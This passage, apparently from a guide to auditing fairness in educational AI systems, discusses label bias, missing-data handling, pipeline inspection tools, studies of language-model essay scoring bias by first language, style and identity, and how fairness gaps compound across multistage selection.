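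They measured accuracy (agreement with the human scores) and the score gap (the other students' average score minus the English learners' average). If the gap in the software's scores differs from the gap in the human scores, the software has changed how far apart the groups appear. The table gives the median gap across questions.

| English learners' answers per question | Questions | Human scores | Natural mix | Equal mix | English learners only | Other students only |
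|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| About 1,000 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| About 200 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the number of questions in the largest and smallest sets, but the p-values fit only the numbers in its methods section, which appear here.)

Significant differences from the human gap appeared only with about 200 English learners' answers per question, and only in the versions trained on equal numbers or on English learners alone. Both versions narrowed the gap, but the one trained only on English learners' answers had a median accuracy of 54%, against 76% for the natural mix. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as happens when a model gives every answer the same score.

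*Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis* (Tang, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly misleading improvement in models that predicted which first-year students would return to an American university the next autumn. About 98% did return, so in some analyses the researchers discarded most of the returners to balance the two outcomes. With the balanced data, the difference in error rates between racial groups usually fell by 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attributed this to the model now predicting badly for every race. An auditor who sees a gap close should therefore check accuracy before concluding that the model is fairer.

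Guo and colleagues conclude that enough data prevents bias and distorted gaps. This is plausible with 30,000 answers, because every version's median gap was within 0.02 of the human one. The result for 1,000 answers is much weaker than it looks, because the statistical test could not have found a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The test compares gaps question by question, and with five questions its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, even if the gap moves the same way on all five.

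The accuracy figures also combine all students. A model that scored 95% of other students' answers correctly but only 80% of English learners' answers would have an overall accuracy of about 93%, the median reported for the largest set. An auditor repeating the experiment should report accuracy for each group.

### What the model is asked to predict

Developers can rarely measure the outcome they care about, so they predict a substitute. Anahideh and colleagues point out that a student's true quality can't be observed directly, and that first-year grades or graduation usually stand in for success. In their data, 56% of students from lower-income families earned a bachelor's degree, compared with 68% from middle-income and 79% from upper-income families. A model that predicts degrees is therefore partly predicting who can afford to finish. This may suit a college deciding whom to offer a bursary,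 but it would mislead one trying to judge applicants' ability.

Tang and colleagues counted a student as returning if the university's records showed an enrolment the next autumn. By that definition, a student who transfers to another university looks the same as one who gives up studying. If one group transfers more often, the model will learn to treat its members as likely failures.

The auditor can sample people who met the target and people who missed it, and find out what happened to them. The auditor can then recalculate the difference between groups using another reasonable target. It is a bad sign if many people in one group count as failures for reasons unrelated to the system's purpose, or if the difference changes greatly with the target.

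It also helps to ask when each input becomes available. Anahideh and colleagues include total college credits and overall college grades among their inputs, but these are complete only when a student leaves. A model that relies on them may accurately predict who will earn a degree, but too late for an adviser to help.

### Who assigns the labels

In automated scoring, the labels are marks that people gave, so an audit that uses those marks as the standard cannot detect any bias in them.

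Suppose 60 of 100 English learners write answers that deserve full marks, but the raters are put off by the grammar and give full marks to only 45 of them. Software that has learned the raters' habits gives full marks to the same 45. Measured against the raters' scores, its accuracy is perfect and its score gap matches the human gap, so it passes the audit, although 15 students have lost marks they earned. Software that correctly gave full marks to all 60 would show 15 errors, all among English learners, and an auditor would report it as biased.

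Guo and colleagues' experiment has this limitation because it treats the gap in human scores as correct. They acknowledge that such gaps may not always be correct, citing research in which American science teachers expected less of English learners and assessed them accordingly. They also cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which writing software added no bias of its own but repeated the bias in human scores.

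Double marking can expose part of the problem. A second rater marks a sample of answers without seeing the first marks, and the auditor compares the two sets by group. If the raters disagree more about English learners' answers, the labels for that group are less reliable. If one rater is harsher than the other on English learners only, at least one of them is treating the group differently. But double marking does not reveal a prejudice that both raters share. Hiding the students' names does not help much either when the writing reveals who is still learning English.

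A variation avoids this problem. Someone corrects the English in a sample of answers without changing the science, and different raters mark the original and corrected versions. If the corrected versions get higher marks on a question meant to test only science, the raters are marking language.

An outside criterion is a result that the original raters had no part in, such as a later examination or a practical task. The auditer takes students with the same mark and compares their results on the outside criterion. If English learners who got 1 out of 2 on the written question do as well in the laboratory as other students who got 2, the written marks probably understate what the English learners know. Guo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Reed and Mercer that used this approach. It examined how well interim writing scores from teachers or expert raters predicted a later writing test, and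 found no evidence of bias against English learners. The criterion must also be fair, because a later test that also penalises weak English would agree with the original marks by sharing their bias.

### Which values are missing

Some people's records have more gaps than others'. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard division of missing data into three kinds, which the statistician Donald Rubin proposed nearly 50 years ago. A school questionnaire that asks how many hours a week students work for pay can illustrate all three.

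If the office loses a random bundle of forms, the answers are missing completely at random. If boys skip the question about working hours more often than girls, but the boys who skip it work the same hours as the boys who answer, the answers are missing at random, a confusing term which means that other recorded facts account for the pattern. If the students who work longest are the most likely to skip the question, the answers are missing not at random, and filling the gaps with the average would make those students look typical.

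For each column, the auditor compares the share of missing values between groups, and between students who later did well and those who did badly. A clear difference is a bad result because it means the values are not missing completely at random. Even if the shares are equal, whether a value is missing may still depend on the value itself. The auditor can check this only by contacting some of the students who left the question blank, because the data doesn't include their answers.

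Records can also go missing when data-cleaning software flags them as faulty and removes them. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, examined whether data errors vary with sex, race and age. An auditor can check for this by counting, for each group, the records that a cleaning tool flags or changes.

### Dropping incomplete records or filling them in

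Anahideh and colleagues used data from the Education Longitudinal Study, which had gaps in many columns. A measure of students' relationships with teachers was missing for 33% of students, and hours of paid work for 12%. Small gaps in different columns added up, so only 1,235 of 5,521 students had complete records. Dropping every student with a gap is the simplest response, but it would remove most of the sample.

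| | All students | With complete records | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,650 | 887 | 24% |
| Asian | 617 | 121 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 451 | 92 | 20% |
| Multiracial | 237 | 41 | 17% |
| Black | 566 | 94 | 17% |

The alternative is imputation, replacing each missing value with an estimate. The researchers tried three methods. Simple imputation uses the column's average. Nearest-neighbour imputation uses the average among the most similar students. Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and combines the results. For each approach, they trained four common kinds of model on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%.

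Imputation made the models more accurate, but the average gap in predicted success between Black or Hispanic students and everyone else grew. The choice among the three methods hardly mattered. The researchers concluded that imputation introduces bias if future students resemble past ones, and suggested that the larger number of minority students in the test set might be part of the reason.

Their counts for one split of the data suggest that this is most of the reason.

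| Students in the test set | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records only: Black (19) | 68% | 79% |
| Complete records only: white (175) | 73% | 83% |
| With imputation: Black (114) | 54% | 68% |
| With imputation: white (727) | 72% | 82% |

Imputing missing values instead of dropping incomplete records raised the gap between white and Black students in predicted success from 4 to 15 percentage points. The gap in actual degrees also rose, from 5 to 18 points, because the two test sets contained different people. Dropping incomplete records seems to have removed many of the Black students who did not finish college, and so probably hid an existing disparity, although 19 students are too few to be sure.

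The direction of the errors also matters. In the published version of the study, *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success*, Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues (2024) gave a reviewer detailed figures for one model trained on imputed data. Among students who earned no degree, the model wrongly predicted success 22 percentage points less often for Black students than for everyone else. Among students who earned a degree, it wrongly predicted failure 7 points more often for Black students. This assumes the second figure is a difference in false negative rates, the only reading that fits the rest of the table. The 2021 paper had warned that a college would overlook struggling Black students. These figures suggest the opposite danger, that using the predictions for admissions could harm capable Black applicants.

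The researchers also simulated a fairer future by scrambling the test data. When they altered the students' recorded race, the differences between groups shrank. That was almost bound to happen, because groups defined by a race label that is unrelated to the rest of the record cannot differ much. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if schools improved.

Studies in other fields give no general rule for choosing how to handle missing values. Arif Khan and colleagues tested 15 methods in 29,736 combinations of data, model and pattern of missing values, and no single method was best for every pattern. Imputing values equally accurately across groups also did not make the resulting models fairer. They mainly studied decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and healthcare, and they removed values from complete datasets to create the gaps, so an auditor in education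 would need to repeat the comparison on local data.

In that comparison, all the models should be tested on the same students. Tang and colleagues ran 6,912 combinations of 11 decisions about data and models, and dropping incomplete records generally gave a better AUC than filling in the missing values. That result is weak support for dropping records if doing so also removed the students who were hardest to predict from the test set. A college can't drop a student whose form is incomplete. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness and Missing Values* that a model that cannot handle gaps will need imputed values, or fewer columns, once it is in use. The auditor can train one model on complete records and another on imputed ones, then test both on everyone. If the model trained on complete records does much worse for one group, the developer should not have dropped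 that group's records.

### Software that watches each preparation step

Developers usually prepare data with a script that joins tables, filters rows and fills gaps, and any of these steps can change who remains in the data. *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2021) describes mlinspect, a free software library that checks for such changes. The library reads an ordinary Python script and builds a graph of its operations. While the script runs, mlinspect keeps each person's group attached to their row, even if the script deletes the group column. After each operation, it counts the rows in each group and alerts the user if the proportions have changed by more than a set threshold.

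The researchers' example is a script that predicts which patients risk serious complications. Joining patients to their medical histories drops anyone without a matching history. Keeping only patients from certain counties can change the mix of ages. When a patient's race is missing, filling in the most common value assigns that patient to the majority. A school's script could have the same problem with joins if it matched the enrolment list to last year's test scores and dropped every child who had arrived since.

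Whether dropping records triggers an alert depends on the threshold. In the Education Longitudinal Study, dropping incomplete records cut Black students' share from 10.3% to 7.6%. An alert set for a change of ten percentage points would not be triggered, but one set for any group losing a fifth of its share would be. Group counts alone would also not show how the makeup of the remaining Black students changed, so the auditor has to count people by group and outcome together.

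Small changes can also accumulate. Grafberger (2024) acknowledges in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* that mlinspect screens operations one at a time. If five filters each reduce a group's share by 8%, the group loses about a third of its share, though no single step crosses a 10% threshold. An auditor can catch this by comparing the group's share in the first table with its share in the last.

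Later tools address whether a change in proportions affects the predictions. Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2023) developed *mlwhatif*, which reruns a script with one thing altered, such as a filter or an imputation method, and reports the effect on accuracy or a fairness measure. Grafberger has also proposed "shadow pipelines", hidden variants that would run while a developer writes the script and suggest improvements. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) presents a system that records how each step transformed the data and lets developers query that history as they work.

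All these tools need the script, which schools that buy their software rarely have. These schools can still ask the supplier how many people were in each group before and after every step.

### Whether more data would help

Some of the experts in Fenu and colleagues' study wanted universities and companies in different countries to collect data under a common framework. Others doubted that a large collection would help, because they thought the causes of bias were local. One contrasted this with face recognition, where very broad groups are relevant.

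Guo and colleagues' results partly support the first view. With the natural mix of students, median accuracy rose from 76% with about 200 English learners' answers per question to 82% with 1,000 and 93% with 30,000, although the questions also differed. More answers give a model more examples of how English learners express a correct idea, but they don't correct for a harsh rater, who will mark the additional answers just as harshly.

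A dataset of any size can fail to show local causes. If a school bus regularly arrives after registration, the children from one village will appear to be absent often. A model trained on national data would learn that absence predicts dropping out, which may be true in general but is wrong about these children. Correcting the error requires talking to someone who knows that the bus arrives late.

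An auditor can find out which situation applies by training the model on a quarter, then half, then all of a group's training records, and testing each version on the same set of group members left out of training. If errors are still falling when all the records are used, it is worth collecting more. If errors have levelled off, more records of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the auditor should look for a problem with the target or the labels, or for relevant facts that nobody recorded.

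Adding artificial records may not make a model fairer. In reply to the same reviewer, Nezami and colleagues tried SMOTE, which generates extra examples of the rarer outcome, here students without a degree. They reported a marginal reduction in unfairness for some subgroups, but for Black students the shortfall in predicted success compared with everyone else grew from 18 to 30 percentage points. The model's overall accuracy also fell, from 84% to 80%.

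## Checking the trained model: scoring and feedback

After checking the data, the auditor tests the model that marks students' work or comments on it. Two kinds of test are useful. A within-level comparison takes real work from different groups, sorts it by the level human raters gave it, and compares the model's errors at each level. It measures what happens to real students, but it may not show why the errors differ between groups. A counterfactual test gives the model two versions of the same work that differ in only one detail, such as the student's name, stated identity or writing style. It can show that the detail affects the result, but not how large the gap is between real groups.

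### Eleven first languages and one scoring model

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, examined a model that scores essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Gayed took a version of Gemma 3, a language model that Google lets anyone download, and trained it further on 480 essays with human scores. The test set held 12,100 other essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 first languages. These essays responded to eight questions that did not appear in the further training.

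At least two people had scored each essay from 1 to 5, but the public dataset gives only a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gayed sorted the model's half-point scores into the same bands. The model and the human raters chose the same band for 78% of the essays and were two bands apart on only two essays. Agreement was similar for every language, from 75.6% for Italian to 79.8% for Turkish.

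An auditor who stopped there would pass the model. The next table, calculated from Gayed's counts, shows the share of essays that the model put in the same band as the human raters, for speakers of four European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) and three East Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese and Korean).

| Band from human raters | European-language writers | East Asian-language writers |
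|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.3% of 321 | 66.0% of 500 |
| Medium | 78% of 2,175 | 90% of 2,084 |
| High | 79% of 1,904 | 56% of 716 |
| All essays | 76% of 4,400 | 79% of 3,300 |

Overall agreement is slightly higher for the East Asian group. But the model lowered 44% of that group's high-rated essays to medium, compared with 21% of the European group's. It also raised more of the European group's low-rated essays.

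The overall figure doesn't show this because the groups differ in proficiency. Human raters put 43% of the European-language essays in the high band but only 22% of the East Asian-language essays, so the band where the model does worst for East Asian writers has little weight in their average. If their essays had been spread across the bands like the European-language ones, the model would have agreed with the human raters on about 73.5% of them, and the group would have been behind instead of ahead.

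Even within a band, agreement can mislead an auditor who doesn't also check the direction of the errors. The model scored East Asian-language writers lower on average than European-language writers in every band, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. Lower scores keep a group's weak essays in the low band, which counts as agreement, and push its strong essays out of the high band, which counts as error. This shift explains why the model appears better at judging East Asian writers' weak essays and worse at judging their strong ones.

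Scores also varied between languages within a region. Measured in standard deviations within each band, German speakers' scores were 0.55 above the average for all writers, while Italian speakers' scores were almost exactly average. Some groups are too small to give reliable estimates. For example, the model's 20% agreement with human raters on German speakers' low-band essays is based on only 15 essays.

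### Bias or better essays?

The low scores do not appear to come from a shortage in the mix of training essays, which Guo and colleagues varied in their experiment on English learners' science answers. Gayed's 480 training essays included 83 by Chinese speakers and only five by Italian speakers, yet Chinese speakers scored below the average for their bands. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52), but Korean speakers scored below average and Spanish speakers above it. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the shift in scores was −0.43, which was not statistically significant. A shortage of examples would have produced a positive correlation.

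The check covers only the number of essays. It does not rule out an effect from the marks on those essays or from the much larger body of text Google originally used to train Gemma.

A more awkward possibility is that the European-language essays really were better. The high band covers human scores of 4, 4.5 and 5, so the human raters could have given the European-language essays in that band an average of 4.6 and the East Asian-language essays 4.3. A model that copied every human score exactly would then show the 0.3-point gap that Gayed found.

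Gayed's figures give this explanation some support. The languages with the largest share of high-band essays also have the speakers who scored highest within each band, in nearly the same order. German comes first on both lists, and Japanese comes last or joint last. A group that writes better overall will probably have more of its medium essays near the top of the medium band. But this doesn't prove that the model is fair, because a model that overreacts to common signs of weak English could produce the same order.

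To settle the question, Gayed would need the original half-point scores or a second set of human ratings for a sample of essays. If the gap disappeared among essays with the same half-point score, most of it would reflect real differences in quality. If it remained, the model would be departing from the human standard. A school that wants to audit its own software should therefore keep the most detailed human marks it has, not just grades or levels.

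Gayed suggests that the effect may not be specific to Gemma, because GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers in an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu. This is only modest support, since both studies used the same collection of essays with the same broad bands. In 2024, the testing organisation ETS analysed a different collection, written by American students. According to The Hechinger Report, that analysis found that GPT-4o marked down Asian American students more than other groups, relative to human scores. The analysis adjusted for randomness in the human ratings, but it compared students by race and ethnicity, not by first language.

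With finer scores, an auditor can use regression to compare students at the same level. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4o and 5,592 essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model to guess the writer's first-language background and to score the essay. When the guess was correct, the gap in scoring between native and non-native speakers was larger, and on some topics so was the scoring error for non-native speakers.

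This could mean the model treats writers differently once it recognises them as non-native. But the essays with the clearest signs of a second language are the easiest to recognise and may also be the hardest to score. The groups were also small, with 26 to 60 non-native speakers on five of the six topics. A counterfactual test avoids the first problem by keeping the quality of the work the same.

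### The same answer in a different style

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the style of answers while trying to preserve their content. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two freely available models, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba, mark the 60 originals and 180 rewrites from 1 to 10. In the prompt, they told both models not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English.

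The table shows how many points the essays lost on average when only the style changed.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons was significant: Qwen took an average of 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

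The essay results are good evidence that an instruction to ignore style may not work. The mathematics results are much weaker evidence of fairness, because both models gave nearly full marks to most answers and their marks barely correlated with the researchers'. A model that gives everyone full marks will pass any counterfactual test, so an auditor should include some wrong answers and confirm that the model marks them down.

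Content is also harder to preserve in an essay than in an equation. Slang does not change a solution of x = 4, but it can make an argument less precise. The researchers wrote the answers and set the reference scores themselves, without independent raters. An auditor can have one group of teachers mark the arguments in the original essays and another group mark those in the rewrites. If the teachers also give the rewrites lower marks, the rewriting probably changed more than the style.

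Whether a penalty is a fault also depends on the marking scheme. In a language examination, grammar is part of what the student has to show, so it is appropriate to take off some marks for errors. The penalties in this experiment are a fault because the instructions excluded style.

### The same work from a different student

One check is to change the student's stated identity while keeping the work the same. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice in May 2024. ChatGPT scored it 1 out of 2 when the writer was described as White and 0 when the writer was described as Black. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes a broader experiment by Warr, in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently when the student's race, social class or type of school changed.

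A single pair like Hardy's is only an illustration, because a chatbot's answers vary at random, so two identical requests might also have received different scores. Hardy found that adding a space or two at the start or end of a prompt could produce a very different document. An auditor needs many pieces of work, several runs of each version, and repeat runs of identical requests to measure the random variation.

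*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk et al., 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers combined 15 descriptions of a student with nine levels of background information, ten counselling situations, ten wordings and three questions. The descriptions included race with gender, family income, immigration background and a neutral "a student". The combinations produced 40,500 prompts for each of six models, or 243,000 answers in total, and the researchers corrected the results for multiple testing. Comparing each group with the neutral description can show whether one group gains or another loses, which comparing two groups directly cannot. Varying the background information can also show whether a model relies less on a label when the prompt gives more information about the student.

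The way a test signals identity can change its conclusion. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signals of race: a first name, a stated identity, a history of earlier conversations, and African American English. They sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice where race and gender should not have affected the answer.

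When names or conversation histories signalled race, the average answers to Black and white users were nearly the same. Dialect and stated identity often produced differences, and the direction sometimes depended on the signal. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured white users. Three different lists of names gave almost identical patterns, so adding another kind of signal is more useful than adding more names.

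These were advice tasks, so the size of the differences may not carry over to marking, but the lesson for test design probably still applies. An auditor who changes only names could miss a model that marks down a dialect. The best signals to test are the ones that reach the model in practice. If a school removes names before marking but students write in their own dialect, the auditor should start with dialect.

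### Why written feedback needs other measures

When a score falls from 4 to 3, the auditor knows the size of the change and which student did worse. Two written comments, however, can differ in subject, tone, amount of criticism and instructions to the student. Their wording will usually differ even when the model receives the same request twice. The auditor first has to check whether the difference exceeds this ordinary variation, and then whether it matters for learning.

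One way to measure the change is to convert each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings have similar values. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, used lists of 3,072 numbers and measured the angle θ between them:

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

The distance is zero when two lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. The researchers tested six models on 600 student essays, half containing words associated with men and half containing words associated with women. In one experiment, they swapped these words, for example turning "he" into "she". In another, they left the essay unchanged and told the model that the writer was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. They also requested feedback on 300 unchanged essays a second time to measure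 how much the feedback ordinarily varies.

Replacing male words with female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by a small but statistically significant amount. The effect sizes were 0.26 to 0.29, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The reverse replacement produced no significant shift. When the researchers stated the writer's gender, three models showed no effect, while the effect sizes were 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B.

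A large distance doesn't prove that either student received worse feedback. If a model addresses one student as John and the other as Emily, the embeddings differ even if the advice is the same. Each stated identity combined a name, pronouns and a type of school, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the change. An auditor can remove names and gendered words from the comments before measuring the distance, and change one detail of the identity at a time.

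Du and colleagues also report differences in wording: feedback for girls was more personal and more directive, while feedback for boys left more choices to the writer. The numerical evidence for this is thin. On a measure of language that supports a student's independence, GPT-4o mini scored 28.0 for boys and 27.1 for girls. The samples came from two models that had shown clear differences, so they do not represent all six models.

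Comparing word counts reveals more about how the feedback changed. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) to comment on 600 eighth-grade essays. They added one sentence to the prompt, saying, for example, that the student was Black, was an English learner or had a learning disability. For each word, they compared the odds of its appearing in two sets of feedback. If "grammar" made up four of every 1,000 words in one set and two in the other, the odds ratio would be about 2. The method makes estimates for rare words more cautious. They kept only words that occurred at least 30 times and showed a statistically significant difference.

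When the prompt described the student as an English learner, words about spelling, vocabulary and verb tense became more common in the feedback, while "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" became less common. Feedback for students described as Black contained more praise and less criticism of unclear claims than feedback for students described as white. The essays were identical, so their quality could not explain these differences. A student who receives praise instead of a comment on a weak argument has less to work with when revising.

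The researchers then took the 20 most distinctive words for each description and measured their share of the feedback. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% with no description to 8.7% with one. The method itself causes some of that rise, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback they counted them in. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the words from feedback on half the essays and counting them in feedback on the other half.

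The word lists were fairly stable with 300 essays and settled at 600. But for race and gender, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same across two writing assignments, so a list from one assignment may not suit another.

Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than stated identities. The effects of a stated identity were also often about ten times as large as those of the students' actual characteristics. Tan and colleagues' main figures therefore apply to tools that state the student's identity to the model, and would exaggerate the differences in a tool that sends only the essay.

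Another option is to count recommendations, which comes closer to measuring what a student would receive. Hardy generated 69 special education plans for a hypothetical child, varying the child's race. Small-group or one-to-one teaching by a teacher appeared in 81% of the 21 plans for a white child, 43% of the 23 for a Hispanic child and 28% of the 25 for a Black child. Timers to keep the child on task appeared in 10%, 4% and 48% of the plans, respectively. Someone reading a single plan would have had no reason to suspect a pattern.

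None of these measures shows whether a difference is justified. For example, an English learner may well want more help with grammar. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting feedback to a student can be useful, but argue that developers should state how and why a tool does it. An auditor can show teachers pairs of comments on the same essay, without the student descriptions, and ask which comment would help the writer more. If teachers consistently prefer the comments written for one group, the other group is probably getting worse feedback. When a description mentions a need such as a learning disability, the auditor should also ask specialist teachers whether the adapted feedback serves that need.

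### The prompt and the model as audit items

The same model can give very different marks when the prompt changes. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five models a short prompt naming the scale and what to score, or a long prompt with the full marking scheme. The table shows how far the average marks from three of the models were from human marks. The first two columns cover 24,728 school essays with one overall mark from 1 to 6. The last two cover 6,482 essays by English learners with six separate marks from 1 to 5, for qualities such as grammar and vocabulary.

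| Model | Overall mark, short prompt | Overall mark, full scheme | Six marks, short prompt | Six marks, full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 | −0.34 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −1.47 | −0.68 | −1.57 | −1.49 |

With the full marking scheme, Llama 70B's overall marks were almost as generous as the human raters', but its six separate marks became harsher. The larger Llama model was harsher than the smaller one in every column. A school cannot assume that a longer prompt or a bigger model will bring a model's marks closer to a teacher's.

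Kucia and colleagues use "bias" to mean the average difference between a model's marks and human marks across all students, so these figures do not compare groups. They still matter for fairness, because the models marked grammar and other features of language especially harshly. A school that replaces one overall mark with separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument could put English learners at a disadvantage that the earlier audit could not have detected.

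The researchers suggest having people mark a small set of essays, estimating how harshly the model marks, and adjusting its marks by that amount. This can correct the average, but adding the same amount to every mark leaves any gap between groups unchanged. If a model marks native speakers 0.3 points too low and English learners 0.8 points too low, adding 0.5 to every mark leaves native speakers 0.2 points too high and English learners 0.3 too low. The human-marked set therefore has to include enough students from each group to measure the gap.

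The system map should record the model's exact version, the full prompt, the marking scheme, any sample essays and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. Gayed set the temperature to zero, which gives the same essay the same score each time, while Du and colleagues kept the default settings because teachers normally use the models that way. The auditor should test the settings that students will encounter, and date the record, since a supplier may update the model without notice. The models in these studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results can guide what to test but cannot replace an audit of a current product.

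The map should also list the student information that enters the prompt. Tan and colleagues point out that a teacher may type it in, or a school's learning platform may supply it from the student's record. Most platforms do not disclose their prompts, so a school may have to make disclosure a condition of purchase. If the prompt includes a student's race and nobody can give a teaching reason for it, the developer should remove it and the auditor should repeat the test. Removing the label will not remove signals of race in the student's writing, so the repeated test should also vary the writing style.

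## Why fair components can add up to an unfair system

Every component of a system can pass its own fairness test while the system as a whole fails. Small differences between groups can multiply from one component to the next, and components that each treat two groups equally can treat them unequally when combined.

### Small gaps multiply

Suppose a college fills an advanced mathematics course in three steps. Software screens the applications, students who pass take an online test, and a model selects from those who pass the test. At each step, 80% of the remaining students in group A get through, compared with 72% in group B. The selection ratio, group B's rate divided by group A's, is 0.9 each time, so each step passes the four-fifths rule.

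| | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate so far, divided by group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Passed the screen | 800 | 720 | 0.90 |
| Passed the online test | 640 | 518 | 0.81 |
| Got a place | 512 | 373 | 0.73 |

The overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, which fails the rule. Three equal steps would each need a ratio of about 0.93 to keep the overall ratio above 0.80.

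The unfairness here comes from tolerating small gaps between groups at each step. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) proves that if every step selects exactly equal shares of the people from both groups who reached it, the final selection also takes equal shares of both. A supplier that tests its ranking model on a general sample of students hasn't shown that the model selects equal shares at a college where two earlier steps decide which students it ranks.

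The auditor therefore needs to know who entered and who left each step. In Barcelona, the job agency's search platform returned the profiles that matched a vacancy, but Galdón-Clavell reports that nobody recorded whom the search had excluded. As a result, an auditor can't calculate the ratio for that step.

### Two checks that each pass half of both groups

Two groups can pass each check at the same rate and still differ widely in how many people pass both. Suppose a summer programme checks students' written work and their spoken answers, and 50 of the 100 applicants in each group pass each check. In group A, the same 50 students pass both. In group B, the two results are independent, so half of the 50 who pass the written check also pass the spoken one, which leaves 25.

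| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the written check | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the spoken check | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both | 50 | 25 |
| Pass at least one | 50 | 75 |

If the programme requires both checks, group B gets in at half the rate of group A. If it accepts either one, group B does better. An auditor who looked only at the first two rows could not tell which group, if any, the system disadvantages.

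This doesn't contradict Emelianov and colleagues' proof, because the spoken check is not fair among the students who reach it. Of those who passed the written check, it passes everyone in group A but only half of group B. This could happen if group B were still learning English, since some of its students might write well but speak hesitantly.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, began the formal study of these effects. They point out that school leavers care about getting into at least one college with enough financial aid to attend, which depends on many separate decisions. In one of their examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of a positive decision. In the other group, half the people are certain of one and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second succeed at least once.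 Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components individually can't reliably show whether the whole system is fair or unfair, because components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system.

Hiring data show how much the overlap between two checks can matter. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied software that shortlists equal numbers of men and women for a manager to choose from. Suppose 70 men and 30 women of similar ability apply, the software shortlists the best ten of each, and the manager hires ten people. If the manager ranks candidates exactly as the software does, the manager picks the ten best of the original hundred, about seven men and three women, so the equal shortlist changes nothing. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the software's, the manager hires about five men and five women.

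The researchers simulated equal shortlists using nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms. The effect on hiring differed by type of job and was sometimes negligible. It varied mainly with how closely the software's ranking matched the manager's. Real managers might respond differently to a changed shortlist. Even so, an audit of the shortlist alone would have passed the software in every case.

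### Equal opportunity across two decisions

Bower and colleagues asked when equal opportunity, meaning equal chances for qualified people in every group, survives a second decision. Suppose a qualified person in group B is (1 + ε) times as likely as one in group A to pass the first step, and (1 + δ) times as likely to pass the second after passing the first. Then:

group B's overall chance = (1 + ε)(1 + δ) × group A's overall chance

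If ε and δ are both zero, the final decision satisfies equal opportunity. The calculation requires that nobody can succeed without passing the first step, and that the second comparison covers only qualified people who reached the second step. The hardest condition to meet is that "qualified" must mean qualified for the final outcome, even at the first step.

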